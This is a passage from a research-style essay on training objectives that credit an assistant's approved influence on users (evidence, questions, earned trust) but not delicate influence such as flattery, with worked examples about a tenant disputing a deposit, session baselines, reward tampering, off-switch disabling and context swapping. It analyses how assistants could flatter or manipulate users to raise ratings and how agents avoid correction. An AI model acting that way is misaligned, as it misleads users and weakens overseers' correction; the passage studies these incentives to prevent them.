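Researchers who study fairness in automated decisions also have to mark which influences are acceptable. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) gives the example of staff at a child-abuse hotline. Race should not directly affect how they treat a report, but it may be acceptable for race to affect the decision through behaviours that predict abuse and may also be associated with race. Designers of an assistant have to make similar distinctions about the user's beliefs, feelings and trust.

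### Four ways to raise a rating

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to help her write to a landlord who has kept her deposit. The assistant asks whether she signed an inventory when she moved in. Her answer lets it write a stronger letter, and she rates the session higher. Designers would normally approve this path because the gain comes from what the assistant learns, not from a change in her. But a question can also have a delicate path, as in the session about the sister. If the assistant asked, "How long has he been treating you like this?", the tenant might give a useful date but also become angrier. A designer would then approve the path through the date and treat the path through her anger as delicate.

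The assistant could also correct the tenant's mistaken belief that her landlord can charge her for a worn carpet, by quoting the clause in her lease that rules this out. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls this rational persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It defines manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Rational persuasion can still end badly. In one of the paper's examples, good arguments convince a person to give a child a nutritious meal, but the person has no way of knowing whether the child is allergic to an ingredient. Approving a path is therefore a judgment about how the influence works, and it doesn't guarantee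 a good result.

A third way is to earn her trust with good answers. She looks up the clause, finds that the assistant quoted it correctly, and relies more on the next answer. Farquhar and colleagues approved a similar effect in their recommendation experiment, where a service could earn loyalty by being good. Approval should probably cover only as much trust as the answers justify, since a user who has found five answers correct may not check the sixth.

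Finally, the assistant could flatter her by saying that she understands tenancy law better than most lawyers. This may also make her rely on the next answer, but she has learned nothing about whether that answer is likely to be right. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) begins its list of possibly manipulative behaviours with charming someone through compliments, praise or superficial sympathy. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that trust and rapport make people more receptive to rational arguments but can also be used to manipulate them.

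Users may not rate the approved kinds of influence more highly. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. That category covers much more than flattery. The data are also observational, so they don't show that the influence caused the ratings.

### One belief, two paths

By the end of the session, the tenant believes her landlord owes her the whole deposit. She may believe it because she read the clause, or because she liked the assistant and took its word. Let $E$ be the evidence she has weighed, $T$ her uncritical trust (her readiness to accept answers without checking them), and $B$ her belief, so that $B = f(E, T)$.

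A designer who marks variables has to give $B$ a single label. Marking it delicate removes the credit for changing it through a correction, and marking it approved also gives credit for changing it through flattery.

A designer who marks paths can approve the one from the message through $E$ to $B$ and treat the one through $T$ to $B$ as delicate. The belief used for scoring is then

$$B = f(E_a, T_{\bar{a}}).$$

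This is what the user would believe after weighing the evidence in the actual message $a$, if she had only as much uncritical trust as she would have had after the default message $\bar{a}$.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) contains the same structure. A protected trait $A$ affects a prediction through two variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The path $A \to X_1 \to$ prediction is unfair, but the path $A \to X_2 \to X_1 \to$ prediction is allowed. Both pass through $X_1$, so labeling $X_1$ itself as unfair or allowed would be wrong for one of the paths. In the tenant's case, her belief corresponds to $X_1$ and the evidence to $X_2$.

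Farquhar and colleagues' method of labelling variables gives the right answer here if $T$ is the variable labelled delicate, because the graph already separates evidence from uncritical trust. With a single variable for "trust", the method could not distinguish a tenant whose trust came from checking the lease from one whose trust came from the compliment. Labelling variables is therefore adequate only when the variables are fine-grained enough. There is a limit to how finely a person's mental states can be divided, and the tenant herself may not know why she believes what she does. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that even a person's preferences and beliefs may be hard to separate cleanly.

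### Plain, ask or flatter

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on which arrows the designer cuts. The assistant needs to know about the inventory, but the tenant's first message doesn't mention it. The assistant can open with a plain answer, a question about the inventory, or flattery.

Uncritical trust has a probability of 0.1 after the plain answer or the question, and 0.9 after flattery. If the assistant asks about the inventory, the tenant reveals the detail with probability 0.6. Otherwise she reveals it with probability 0.7 if she trusts the assistant uncritically and 0.2 if she doesn't. Her rating at the end is

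$$Y = 2 + 3D + 4T,$$

where $D$ is 1 if she has revealed the detail and $T$ is 1 if she trusts the assistant uncritically. Both are otherwise 0.

After flattery, the probability that she reveals the detail is $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.65$. Her expected rating is therefore $2 + 3 \times 0.65 + 4 \times 0.9 = 7.55$. The same calculation for the other messages, and for two ways of removing the effect of trust, gives these scores:

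| Opening message | Ordinary score | Arrow from trust to rating cut | Trust as after the plain message everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.15 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| Ask | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Flatter | 7.55 | 4.35 | 3.15 |

Flattery has the highest ordinary score by a wide margin, and it still scores higher than the question after the obvious fix, which is to stop trust from affecting the rating directly. To do this, we calculate the part of the rating that depends directly on trust using the trust she would have had after the plain message. This lowers flattery's score to $2 + 3 \times 0.65 + 4 \times 0.1 = 4.35$.

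Flattery still scores highest because trust also raises the score indirectly, through the tenant's reply. A trusting tenant gives more detail about herself, so the assistant writes a better letter and gets a higher rating. Flattery leads the plain message by 4.40, of which 3.20 comes directly from trust and 1.20 comes through the added detail. Cutting the direct arrow removes only the 3.20, and the remaining 1.20 is more than the 1.05 that the assistant gains by asking.

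To close the leak, the designer has to use the level of trust that the plain message would produce everywhere trust appears, including where it affects the reply. The probability that a flattered tenant reveals the detail then falls to 0.25, the same as after the plain message. Flattery now scores 3.15, and the question scores better.

The stricter rule, which blocks a path if any part of it is delicate, seems better for conversations than a looser rule that permits any path through useful information. Some definitions of fairness are loose in this way. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes one that permits any path through a *resolving variable*, which is a variable that a sensitive trait influences in a way people accept as nondiscriminatory. A designer might treat the detail as a resolving variable because the inventory is useful information however the assistant obtained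 it. The path from flattery through trust to the detail would then earn credit, and the assistant would learn to flatter. Almost everything a user writes is useful to the assistant in some way, so the looser rule would excuse most ways of getting her to write it.

Designers can also choose whether to list the delicate paths and credit the rest, or list the approved paths and block the rest. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) allows both. In the example, the two lists give the same result if the designer has noticed the leak. If not, the assistant would get credit for flattery under a list of delicate paths, but not under a list containing only "question, detail, rating". However, if designers list approved paths, the assistant gets no credit for good effects that nobody thought to include.

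A fourth possible message asks about the inventory and also flatters the tenant. If she still reveals the detail with probability 0.6, the ordinary score is $2 + 1.8 + 3.6 = 7.40$. With trust held at its plain-message level everywhere, the score is 4.20, the same as for the question alone, so the objective gives the assistant no reason either to add flattery or to leave it out.

### Marking parts of the message

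Designers can also mark parts of the message instead of parts of the user. This approach builds on treatment decomposition, which Robins and Richardson introduced in 2010. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes it as splitting a treatment into meaningful components that each affect the outcome by a different path. A message splits naturally into content and framing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a related distinction between reasons that a person can consciously evaluate and emotional framing, which can sway judgment regardless of an argument's merits.

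If $a^c$ is the content of a message and $\bar{a}^f$ is a plain framing, the assistant's credit depends on $Y(a^c, \bar{a}^f)$, the score the same content would have earned if it had been put plainly. In the tenant example, the flattering opening has the same content as the plain one, so it scores 3.15. The flattering question scores 4.20. These results match the earlier ones, but the designer can get them without imagining a user whose mind is partly in one state and partly in another. *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) describes this advantage for medicine, where the method can help design new treatments that include or exclude a particular causal path. A developer could likewise have the plain version written and send it to real users.

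The method requires each component to act only through its own path. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) uses knee surgery to show how hard this requirement is to meet. The quality of the artificial knee and the quality of the surgeon are clearly separate, but both probably affect how fast the patient walks afterwards, so neither can isolate the effect that occurs through walking speed. The double role of the user's reply also causes a problem.

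Content and framing overlap in a similar way. Carroll and colleagues give the example of stopping someone from boarding a plane by telling them about recent crashes. Every statement is true and may be plainly worded, so the manipulation is entirely in the choice of content. Framing can also be legitimate, since an upset tenant may take in a correction only if the assistant delivers it kindly. Marking all framing as delicate would deny the assistant credit for that kindness.

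A related approach is to label the tactics in a transcript. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models for 15 manipulation strategies in four-turn conversations with a simulated user, and also scored how well the user kept independent judgment. A form of sycophancy was among the three most frequent strategies, and users showed less independence where this sycophancy was stronger. However, obfuscation had no significant relationship with independence, and users showed slightly more independence where there was more "strategic sandbagging".

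Experiments with people also suggest that a model's use of manipulative tactics can be a poor guide to its effects. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Those in the experimental groups discussed public policy, finance or health with a model for at least five exchanges. The model could change their beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much they changed. A path-specific objective needs a measure of how much of the rating came from flattery, and a label for flattery can't provide one, though it can identify a message that designers dislike.

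### Rival accounts of manipulation

Designers who want to avoid deciding case by case have no agreed definition of manipulation to apply. Carroll and colleagues identify four concepts on which existing definitions depend, and each would lead to a different marking of the tenant's session.

| Concept | Question it asks | What a designer would mark as delicate |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does the influence raise the system's reward? | All four effects, if each raises the rating |
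| Intent | Does the system act in order to have this influence? | Any of the four that the assistant uses as a means to the rating |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of the influence? | Trust from flattery, and anything else she doesn't notice |
| Harm | Does the influence leave the person worse off? | Any of the four that turns out badly for her |

Incentive alone is too broad a criterion. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that choose the order of maths exercises. These systems have an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless without it. Kenton and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a message is manipulative if the person's response benefits the agent and results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure. This definition probably includes the flattery and excludes the correction. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that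 it also includes graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and jokes that need a moment of false belief to work.

A test based on incentives also misses some manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that language models learn from human writing that contains manipulation, and may imitate it even when it earns no reward.

Designers can test for intent as Ward and colleagues do with Bob's garage fire, by checking whether the agent would still act the same way if the outcome were going to happen anyway. If the plain message produced as much trust as flattery does, it would also score 7.55 and the assistant would have no need to flatter, so an assistant that flatters to maximise its rating intends to gain trust. Similarly, if the plain message brought out the detail as often as the question does, it would also score 4.20, so an assistant that chooses the question intends to get the detail.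 The test identifies the reason for each message, but designers still have to decide which reasons are acceptable.

The test can also go wrong with language models. In an example from Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 gave the first translation in order to teach the user how to make the explosive.

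Covertness comes closer to separating the four cases. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and that someone who knows and does not agree has been coerced. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gives evidence that language models covertly steer their advice towards their own opinions. Altering a model's internal activations to push against those opinions could reverse its replies on moral questions, though one model barely changed. When users openly asked for arguments against a model's side, every model argued strongly for the requested side, even under the same intervention. On a covertness standard, the slanted advice is delicate but the requested arguments are not.

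But people can recognise manipulation while it is happening. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, describes everyday cases of unconcealed emotional manipulation, including some in which the target actively cooperates. The tenant may know that the assistant is flattering her and still trust it more. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) allows for such cases by treating hiddenness as one of several features of manipulation, not all of which have to be present.

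Designers ultimately want to prevent harm, and some laws depend on it. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. However, using harm to mark paths gives odd results. Flattery would be acceptable if it happened to lead the tenant to the right letter, and an accurate correction would be unacceptable if it led her into a lawsuit she lost. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separate outcome harm from process harm, the damage manipulation does to a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds.

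Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, offers an alternative that does not require a view about the system's mental states. Under this standard, a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. This covers misleading selections of true facts and well-meant deception, such as hiding evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people will correctly believe that vaccines are generally safe. But the standard judges a statement by the choice it leads to, so flattery would pass if it led the tenant to a choice she would have endorsed under those conditions.

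A path-specific objective must define approved influence by how it works, because two paths can lead to the same result. El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation therefore fits best. It would classify the question, the correction and the trust from good answers as approved, and the flattery as delicate. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

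### Who decides what is delicate

The main objection is that the marking is a moral choice, which the designer can't derive from the mathematics. In the tenant example, if the designer treats the detail as a resolving variable, the assistant learns to flatter; otherwise it learns to ask, even though the probabilities are the same in both cases. Farquhar and colleagues list the choice of what is delicate among the limitations of their method and call it a "complicated ethical decision". Carroll and colleagues go further, arguing that such methods hide value judgments inside technical choices. For instance, a designer who measures influence against the way a user's politics would have developed "naturally" has assumed that this development is acceptable, even if it would have made the user more extreme.

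One reply is that designers who train on the ordinary rating without drawing a graph still make a moral choice, since they approve every path. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* adds that causal language can make value judgments more explicit. A critic can ask why the graph still has an arrow from trust to the tenant's reply. A single number from a rating model is harder to question in this way. This answers the charge of hidden values only if developers publish the graph and the default they used.

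El-Sayed and colleagues offer a different reason to think the problem is manageable: people agree more about bad methods than about bad outcomes. Encouraging calorie counting may be good for one user and dangerous for another who is already underweight, but people widely agree that exploiting someone's biases is wrong. They may still disagree about particular cases, such as how much warmth from an assistant counts as flattery.

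People other than the developer can also help decide which influence is approved. *Causal Multi-Level Fairness* (2020) suggests that domain experts and policymakers can guide the choice of fair and unfair paths. Tarsney's standard would make part of the decision an experiment, in which a sample of users get the relevant information and time to think, and are then asked which choices they endorse. Someone would still have to decide what information is relevant, but that seems a narrower question than which beliefs are good for people.

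Users could also decide which influence to approve. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about their *meta-preferences*, or preferences about how a system should influence them. A user might ask for help in becoming more interested in mathematics, and the designers could then approve paths that they would otherwise block. Carroll and colleagues warn that companies may profit from ignoring these wishes and that some wishes may be unethical to fulfil.

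They also mention asking users afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. That would be a poor test for uncritical trust, because a tenant who has come to accept whatever the assistant writes will probably approve of that change too. It would be safer to ask her before the session begins.

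## Choosing the baseline when influence builds up over turns

To use a path-specific objective in a multi-turn session, designers have to choose a default for the user's delicate state and decide when it starts. If the default restarts at every turn, the assistant can again get credit for early flattery, which the designers wanted to prevent. If it starts only once, the default conversation may soon have little in common with the real one.

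### Three ways to fill in the delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate what the delicate state would have been, and used all three in their recommendation experiment. In the tenant's case, the delicate state could be uncritical trust.

| Method | Trust that designers fill in | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | What she would have if a different, trustworthy assistant were writing | A good simulation of how she would respond to that assistant |
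| Rule for the state | What a formula predicts from her present state | Knowledge of how trust usually changes |
| Frozen value | What she had at a chosen moment | A measurement from that moment, and reason to expect little change |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the reference policy the most principled of the three methods and regard the other two as heuristics. The reference could be an assistant instructed to answer plainly. It should not be an assistant that does nothing, because inaction is not always safe, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. A system that stops steering a car on a motorway will probably cause a crash. Silence would be a similarly poor default for a user who has just written that she is in danger.

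A rule for the state takes less work, but people may not all follow the same rule. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a claim with GPT-5, which argued against their starting view, and reported their belief after each of its messages. Of the 84 people whose reports the researchers sorted into groups, 44 moved by an average of only 0.04 on a normalised scale. The other 40 moved by an average of 0.44, with a large early shift and then a partial return. A rule that adds the same small amount at every turn would fit neither group. The study measured belief, not trust, and asking people the same question repeatedly may itself steady their answers. Even so, a designer would need similar data on trust before relying on a formula.

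### One baseline for the session or a new one at every turn

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Designers judge the assistant by Alice's original preferences if they fix the baseline at the start, and by her later preference for fast food if they reset it.

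Resetting the baseline seems right if Alice changed her mind for her own reasons, but wrong if the assistant had learned that soothing her health worries made her easier to satisfy. The baseline has to be chosen before anyone knows which of these will happen.

Farquhar and colleagues' general formulas estimate the delicate state from its value at the current step, which amounts to resetting the baseline at each step. In their recommendation experiment, however, they froze users' preferences at their initial values.

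Resetting is compatible with the path-specific objective if designers do it in a particular way. To score the message at turn $t$, they estimate the delicate state from what was true just before that message, and they use this estimate for turn $t$ and all later turns. With $r$ for the reward at each turn, $S_k$ for the robust state at turn $k$, and $\bar{Z}^{(t)}_k$ for the delicate state at turn $k$ as estimated just before message $t$, the score of that message is

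$$J_t = \sum_{k \geq t} r\big(S_k, \bar{Z}^{(t)}_k\big).$$

The next message gets a new estimate and a separate score.

### How early flattery regains its credit

A simpler procedure is to compute one reward per turn, fill in the trust that the user had at the start of that turn, and add up the rewards over the session:

$$\sum_k r(S_k, Z_k).$$

This works within a single turn because the user's initial trust in the assistant comes before any compliment she reads in that turn. But the compliment can change how much she trusts the assistant when the next turn begins.

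Suppose the tenant rates every turn and uncritical trust adds 4 points to each rating. She arrives with a 0.1 probability of trusting the assistant uncritically. As in the earlier example, a plain message leaves that probability at 0.1 and flattery raises it to 0.9. Leaving aside everything else that affects her ratings, trust contributes these points:

| First message | Turn one | Turn two, using trust at the start of turn two | Turn two, using trust from before the first message |
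|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Flatter | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

With the simpler procedure, the flatterer gets 3.2 extra points in turn two, the same amount that cutting the direct arrow from trust to rating removed in the earlier example. If the trust lasts, each later turn adds another 3.2, so one compliment at the start of a ten-turn session earns 28.8 extra points.

The leak occurs because the tenant's trust at the start of turn two depends on the first message. This breaks Farquhar and colleagues' condition that the filled-in value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action that designers are scoring. The summed reward therefore contains a directed path from the first message through trust to the second rating, and the graph test again allows a control incentive. The last column of the table satisfies the condition because the assistant's messages cannot affect the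 trust that existed before the first one.

A single rating at the end of the session doesn't avoid the problem. If designers use the user's trust at the start of the last turn as the baseline, every earlier compliment can still raise the score.

Carroll and colleagues show how strong the incentive to change a user's preferences can become when designers add up rewards that each reflect the user's preferences at the time. In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100, so converting him yields the highest total in any session of more than two steps. They also prove a more general result for a simple class of models in which a user's preferences can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it,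 a long enough session always creates an incentive to cause the change.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws a similar distinction for agents that can alter their own reward function. A standard agent adds up its rewards using whichever function is in force at each step, so it can gain by altering the function. The proposed alternative evaluates all future steps with the function in force when the agent chooses its action.

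In the paper's example, a reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks, and if the agent passes by a user, the user will correct the function to reward diamonds instead. The standard agent changes the function to reward both and collects both. An agent that evaluates the future with its current function has no reason to make this change, but it may still avoid the user, because after the correction it would stop collecting rocks. Removing the incentive to avoid the user requires the agent to plan as if its current function would also govern its later actions.

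The conversational equivalent would be an assistant that expects a new baseline at each later turn. Even with the leak closed, it might gain by keeping the user from changing her mind, so that its later messages keep serving her current preferences. Designers therefore have to specify both which trust to fill in and how the assistant should predict its own later messages.

### Context swapping

Context swapping, also used in the recommendation experiment, gives the later rewards to a different assistant. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, train several learners in parallel and move each one to another copy of the environment after every step. With ten assistants and ten users, the assistant that flattered the tenant in turn one would write to someone else in turn two, and another assistant would receive the 3.2 points.

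Krueger and colleagues tested context swapping on a game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now but gains a full point at the next step. They wanted learners that considered only the present reward and so never cooperated. A simple learner behaved as intended. When the researchers added an outer loop of selection, as in the recommendation experiment, the learners often began to cooperate. Context swapping reduced cooperation to almost its original level in most settings, but with ten learners and selection after every step, it still occurred up to 20% of the time.

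Farquhar and colleagues point out that swapping weakens the control incentive but doesn't remove it, because the method reuses its contexts. In the example with ten assistants, the flatterer returns to the tenant in turn eleven and collects its 3.2 points then if she still trusts it. The copies also diverge as training continues, because nothing resets them to match the starting point of each new decision. Farquhar and colleagues say this is why swapping works poorly over many steps, and Krueger and colleagues also found it ineffective in the recommendation simulation.

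Another weakness of swapping for assistants is that it requires separate learners. If copies of one model wrote every turn, and developers trained that model on all the copies' rewards together, rewards that one copy earned through another's flattery would still teach the model to flatter.

### The costs of a fixed start

No message can affect a baseline value recorded before the session, so the assistant's influence can't leak into it, but the value can go out of date. Suppose the tenant arrives furious and designers treat her anger as delicate. Halfway through the session, the landlord emails to offer most of the deposit back, and she calms down. An objective that still uses her original anger may give more credit for a threatening letter than for a polite acceptance.

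The same happens if she calms down because of something she has learned. Carroll and colleagues call the general problem "lock-in" and illustrate it with a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user named Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Using the user's initial preferences as the baseline doesn't guarantee that those preferences stay the same either. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. A system that maximises reward according to his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though he then rates every step at −10. His preferences change as a side effect of fulfilling his ambition.

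The way designers divide the user state into delicate and robust parts determines how much legitimate learning a fixed start leaves out. If they treat only uncritical trust as delicate, what the tenant has read in her lease belongs to the robust part, which stays up to date. If they treat all her beliefs as delicate, the objective leaves out everything she has learned since the session began.

Designers could run a reference policy from the start instead of freezing a value. The reference user can then change, but in response to a different conversation. In the session about the sister, the reference assistant sends only the bare draft. The user thanks it, sends the message and leaves. In the real session she is still writing four turns later and asks whether to cancel the visit. The reference conversation has no fourth turn at which to measure her resentment. If designers use her state from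 when she left, they have to predict how someone with no resentment would rate a message cancelling the visit, which such a person would probably never have requested.

Fresh and Shin warn that when each step depends on the path so far, some counterfactuals are ill-posed as well as unobserved. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in any environment where ordinary actions have large, unpredictable effects, because the real state soon differs from the baseline state whatever the agent does.

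Even a reference conversation that lasts long enough can omit an important correction from the user. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent judged by what would have happened under a safe reference policy may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under that policy. For example, a tenant might read her lease because the assistant quoted it, then ask for a different kind of letter. The assistant could ignore her request if she would not have made it in the reference conversation.

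### Drift without an incentive

Influence can also build up when the objective gives the assistant no reason to seek it. Suppose each helpful, polite answer raises the probability of uncritical trust by 0.02 as a side effect, and designers reject any message that raises it by more than 0.05. Every message passes, but after 20 turns the probability has risen by 0.4, half the effect of the flattery. A reset baseline misses this total because it measures each turn's change from the trust already accumulated. The limit would even allow the probability to rise from 0 to 1 over 20 turns.

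*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) uses the term "structural drift" for the movement away from reality that remains even when the user is perfectly rational and the interaction is simple. It treats this drift as the minimum to expect, before accounting for the complications of real conversations.

Drift may slow down, however. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that a model's divergence from a reference policy fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing throughout a conversation. The paper measured drift in the model's behaviour, not in the user, but the partial return that Moore and colleagues observed suggests that people may also tend to recover somewhat. If the tenant lost a tenth of her accumulated extra trust at each turn while gaining 0.02, the total would reach about 0.18 by turn 20 and eventually level off at 0.2. The total at turn 20 would be less than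 half the earlier one but still far above the limit for a single turn.

A limit on each turn is better suited to sudden changes than to slow drift, which requires a limit that covers more than one turn. A per-turn limit would probably have caught the early jumps among the more persuadable participants in Moore and colleagues' study.

### Session budgets

The most direct remedy is a budget for the total change in the delicate state over a session. With a budget of 0.1, a drift of 0.02 per turn would reach the limit after five turns, whether or not the assistant had any incentive to cause the drift. Carroll and colleagues consider the strictest version, a budget of zero, which allows only policies under which the user's preferences develop exactly as they would if the system did nothing. In most of their examples, the only such policy is to do nothing. A positive budget is less restrictive,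 but someone has to decide how large it should be.

A budget that is part of the objective also brings back a control incentive, as an impact penalty does. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, but penalized for any difference from what would have happened without the agent. It takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. If beliefs counted towards the budget, an assistant that had corrected the tenant's mistake could similarly regain some of its budget by talking her back into the mistake.

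Undoing an earlier effect, known in this literature as offsetting, is sometimes desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it behind itself, or the wind may knock over a vase indoors. Likewise, an assistant that has encouraged too much trust should remind the user to check its answers. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests allowing all offsetting and relying on the task reward to protect the effects the task is meant to produce. Lindner and colleagues object that in many tasks the agent earns rewards along the way, with no distinct final state to reward. Most conversations seem to work this way.

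*Low impact agency* (2023) discusses a compromise in which the baseline stays fixed for a limited number of steps and then resets. With five-turn windows, the drift of 0.02 per turn would add up to 0.1 and exceed a limit of 0.05 per window. The assistant could still gain from offsetting within a window, and effects that appear after the window closes would not count toward the limit.

### Rerunning the reference policy from each turn

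Designers could instead start a new reference conversation from the real history before every message. To score the fourth message, they would simulate how the user's trust would develop if the reference assistant took over at turn four, and use that trajectory from turn four onward. The fifth message would have its own simulation and score, as in the formula for $J_t$. This closes the leak while accounting for everything the user has learned so far. Each reference conversation also begins with a reply the user really wrote, so it has less time to diverge.

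The simulation has to run to the end of the session because some effects appear late. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact immediately afterwards, and by the time it breaks, the reset baseline already includes the broken vase. Similarly, a user might dismiss a remark about her sister when she reads it but start brooding on it three turns later.

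*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) gives an example of how much a one-step comparison can miss. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Comparing "disable now" with "wait one step" gives a penalty of 1, because an agent that waits can still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing "disable now" with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

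Rerunning the reference policy takes a lot of computation, since scoring a 20-turn session with one rerun per message requires 210 simulated turns. The method also depends on a simulated user who responds as the real one would. Moore and colleagues compared GPT-5's arguments with a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. When an ordinary language model played the user, repetition moved its belief more than the arguments did, by 0.076 on average. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved its belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments hardly moved it. With such a simulated user, even a plain reference assistant could appear to change people's minds dramatically, and the filled-in state would contain influence that no real user would have experienced.

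A simulator with an explicit network of related beliefs did better on this test because its beliefs shifted less in response to repetition than to argument. But the two simulators were almost equally accurate at predicting where particular people ended up, with average errors of 0.143 and 0.145.

Even a perfect simulation would not remove slow drift, because each new reference conversation starts with the user's current level of trust, including trust that built up as a side effect.

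### Shortening the credit horizon

Designers could also score each message only by the reward from its own turn. The first message would then get no credit for the tenant's higher rating in turn two, and the flatterer would lose its 3.2 points. This remedy takes the least work because it needs no reference conversation.

A one-turn horizon also removes credit for useful preparation. The question about the inventory helps in the next turn, when the assistant can write a better letter, so an assistant with a one-turn horizon has no reason to ask it. A two-turn horizon credits the question, but it also restores the flatterer's 3.2 points if designers fill in trust separately at the start of each turn.

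Carroll and colleagues add that a short horizon can hide the harms of influence. In their example, clickbait earns a higher immediate reward but makes users lose faith in later recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead avoids it.

A short horizon also doesn't always make a learner short-sighted. In the cooperation game, Krueger and colleagues trained agents to consider only the present reward, with no outer loop to select among them. In three of five runs, the agents still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. They attribute this to a correlation in the training data: an agent that mostly repeats itself tends to cooperate right after cooperating, and the earlier cooperation raises its reward. An assistant that flatters in most turns could learn from a similar correlation, because each compliment would appear to earn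 the high rating that earlier compliments produced.

Scoring each message against its own rerun seems the best of these remedies for early flattery, provided the simulated users are good enough. Catching drift also requires a session budget. Designers could keep the budget out of the reward and apply it as a check on finished sessions, so that the assistant gains nothing within a session by undoing what a user has learned. But if they repeatedly kept only the models that passed, they would be selecting for whatever helps a model pass. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, this kind of selection was enough to bring out an incentive that ordinary training had left hidden.

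## Estimating what one assistant message does

All of these baselines depend on predicting how a message changes a user. Developers have to estimate this from real conversations, starting with the message's total effect before dividing it between approved and delicate paths. Even the total effect is hard to estimate, because the user's reply influences what the assistant writes next.

### Two comparisons that fail

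Medical researchers have the same problem with treatments that continue over time. One example in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* is zidovudine, a drug for HIV. A patient's CD4 count, which measures a type of immune cell, predicts both survival and whether the patient will get the drug, and earlier treatment affects the count. Statisticians call such a variable a *time-varying confounder*, and the user's reply plays the same role in a conversation.

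Suppose many tenants ask an assistant whether they have a good case against their landlords. The developer makes the assistant open at random with a reassuring message or a plain one. A tenant's reply expresses doubt with probability 0.3 after the reassuring opening and 0.7 after the plain one. The assistant then reassures her with probability 0.8 if it sees doubt and 0.2 if it doesn't. At the end, she rates her confidence in her case from 0 to 100:

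$$Y = 60 - 30R_1 + 10A_1,$$

where $R_1$ is 1 if her reply expressed doubt and $A_1$ is 1 if the second message was reassuring. The opening, $A_0$, is not in this formula because it affects her confidence only through her reply and what follows from it. For every 100 tenants who get each opening, the results are:

| Opening | Reply | Second message | Tenants | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
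| Reassuring | Doubt | Reassuring | 24 | 40 |
| Reassuring | Doubt | Plain | 6 | 30 |
| Reassuring | No doubt | Reassuring | 14 | 70 |
| Reassuring | No doubt | Plain | 56 | 60 |
| Plain | Doubt | Reassuring | 56 | 40 |
| Plain | Doubt | Plain | 14 | 30 |
| Plain | No doubt | Reassuring | 6 | 70 |
| Plain | No doubt | Plain | 24 | 60 |

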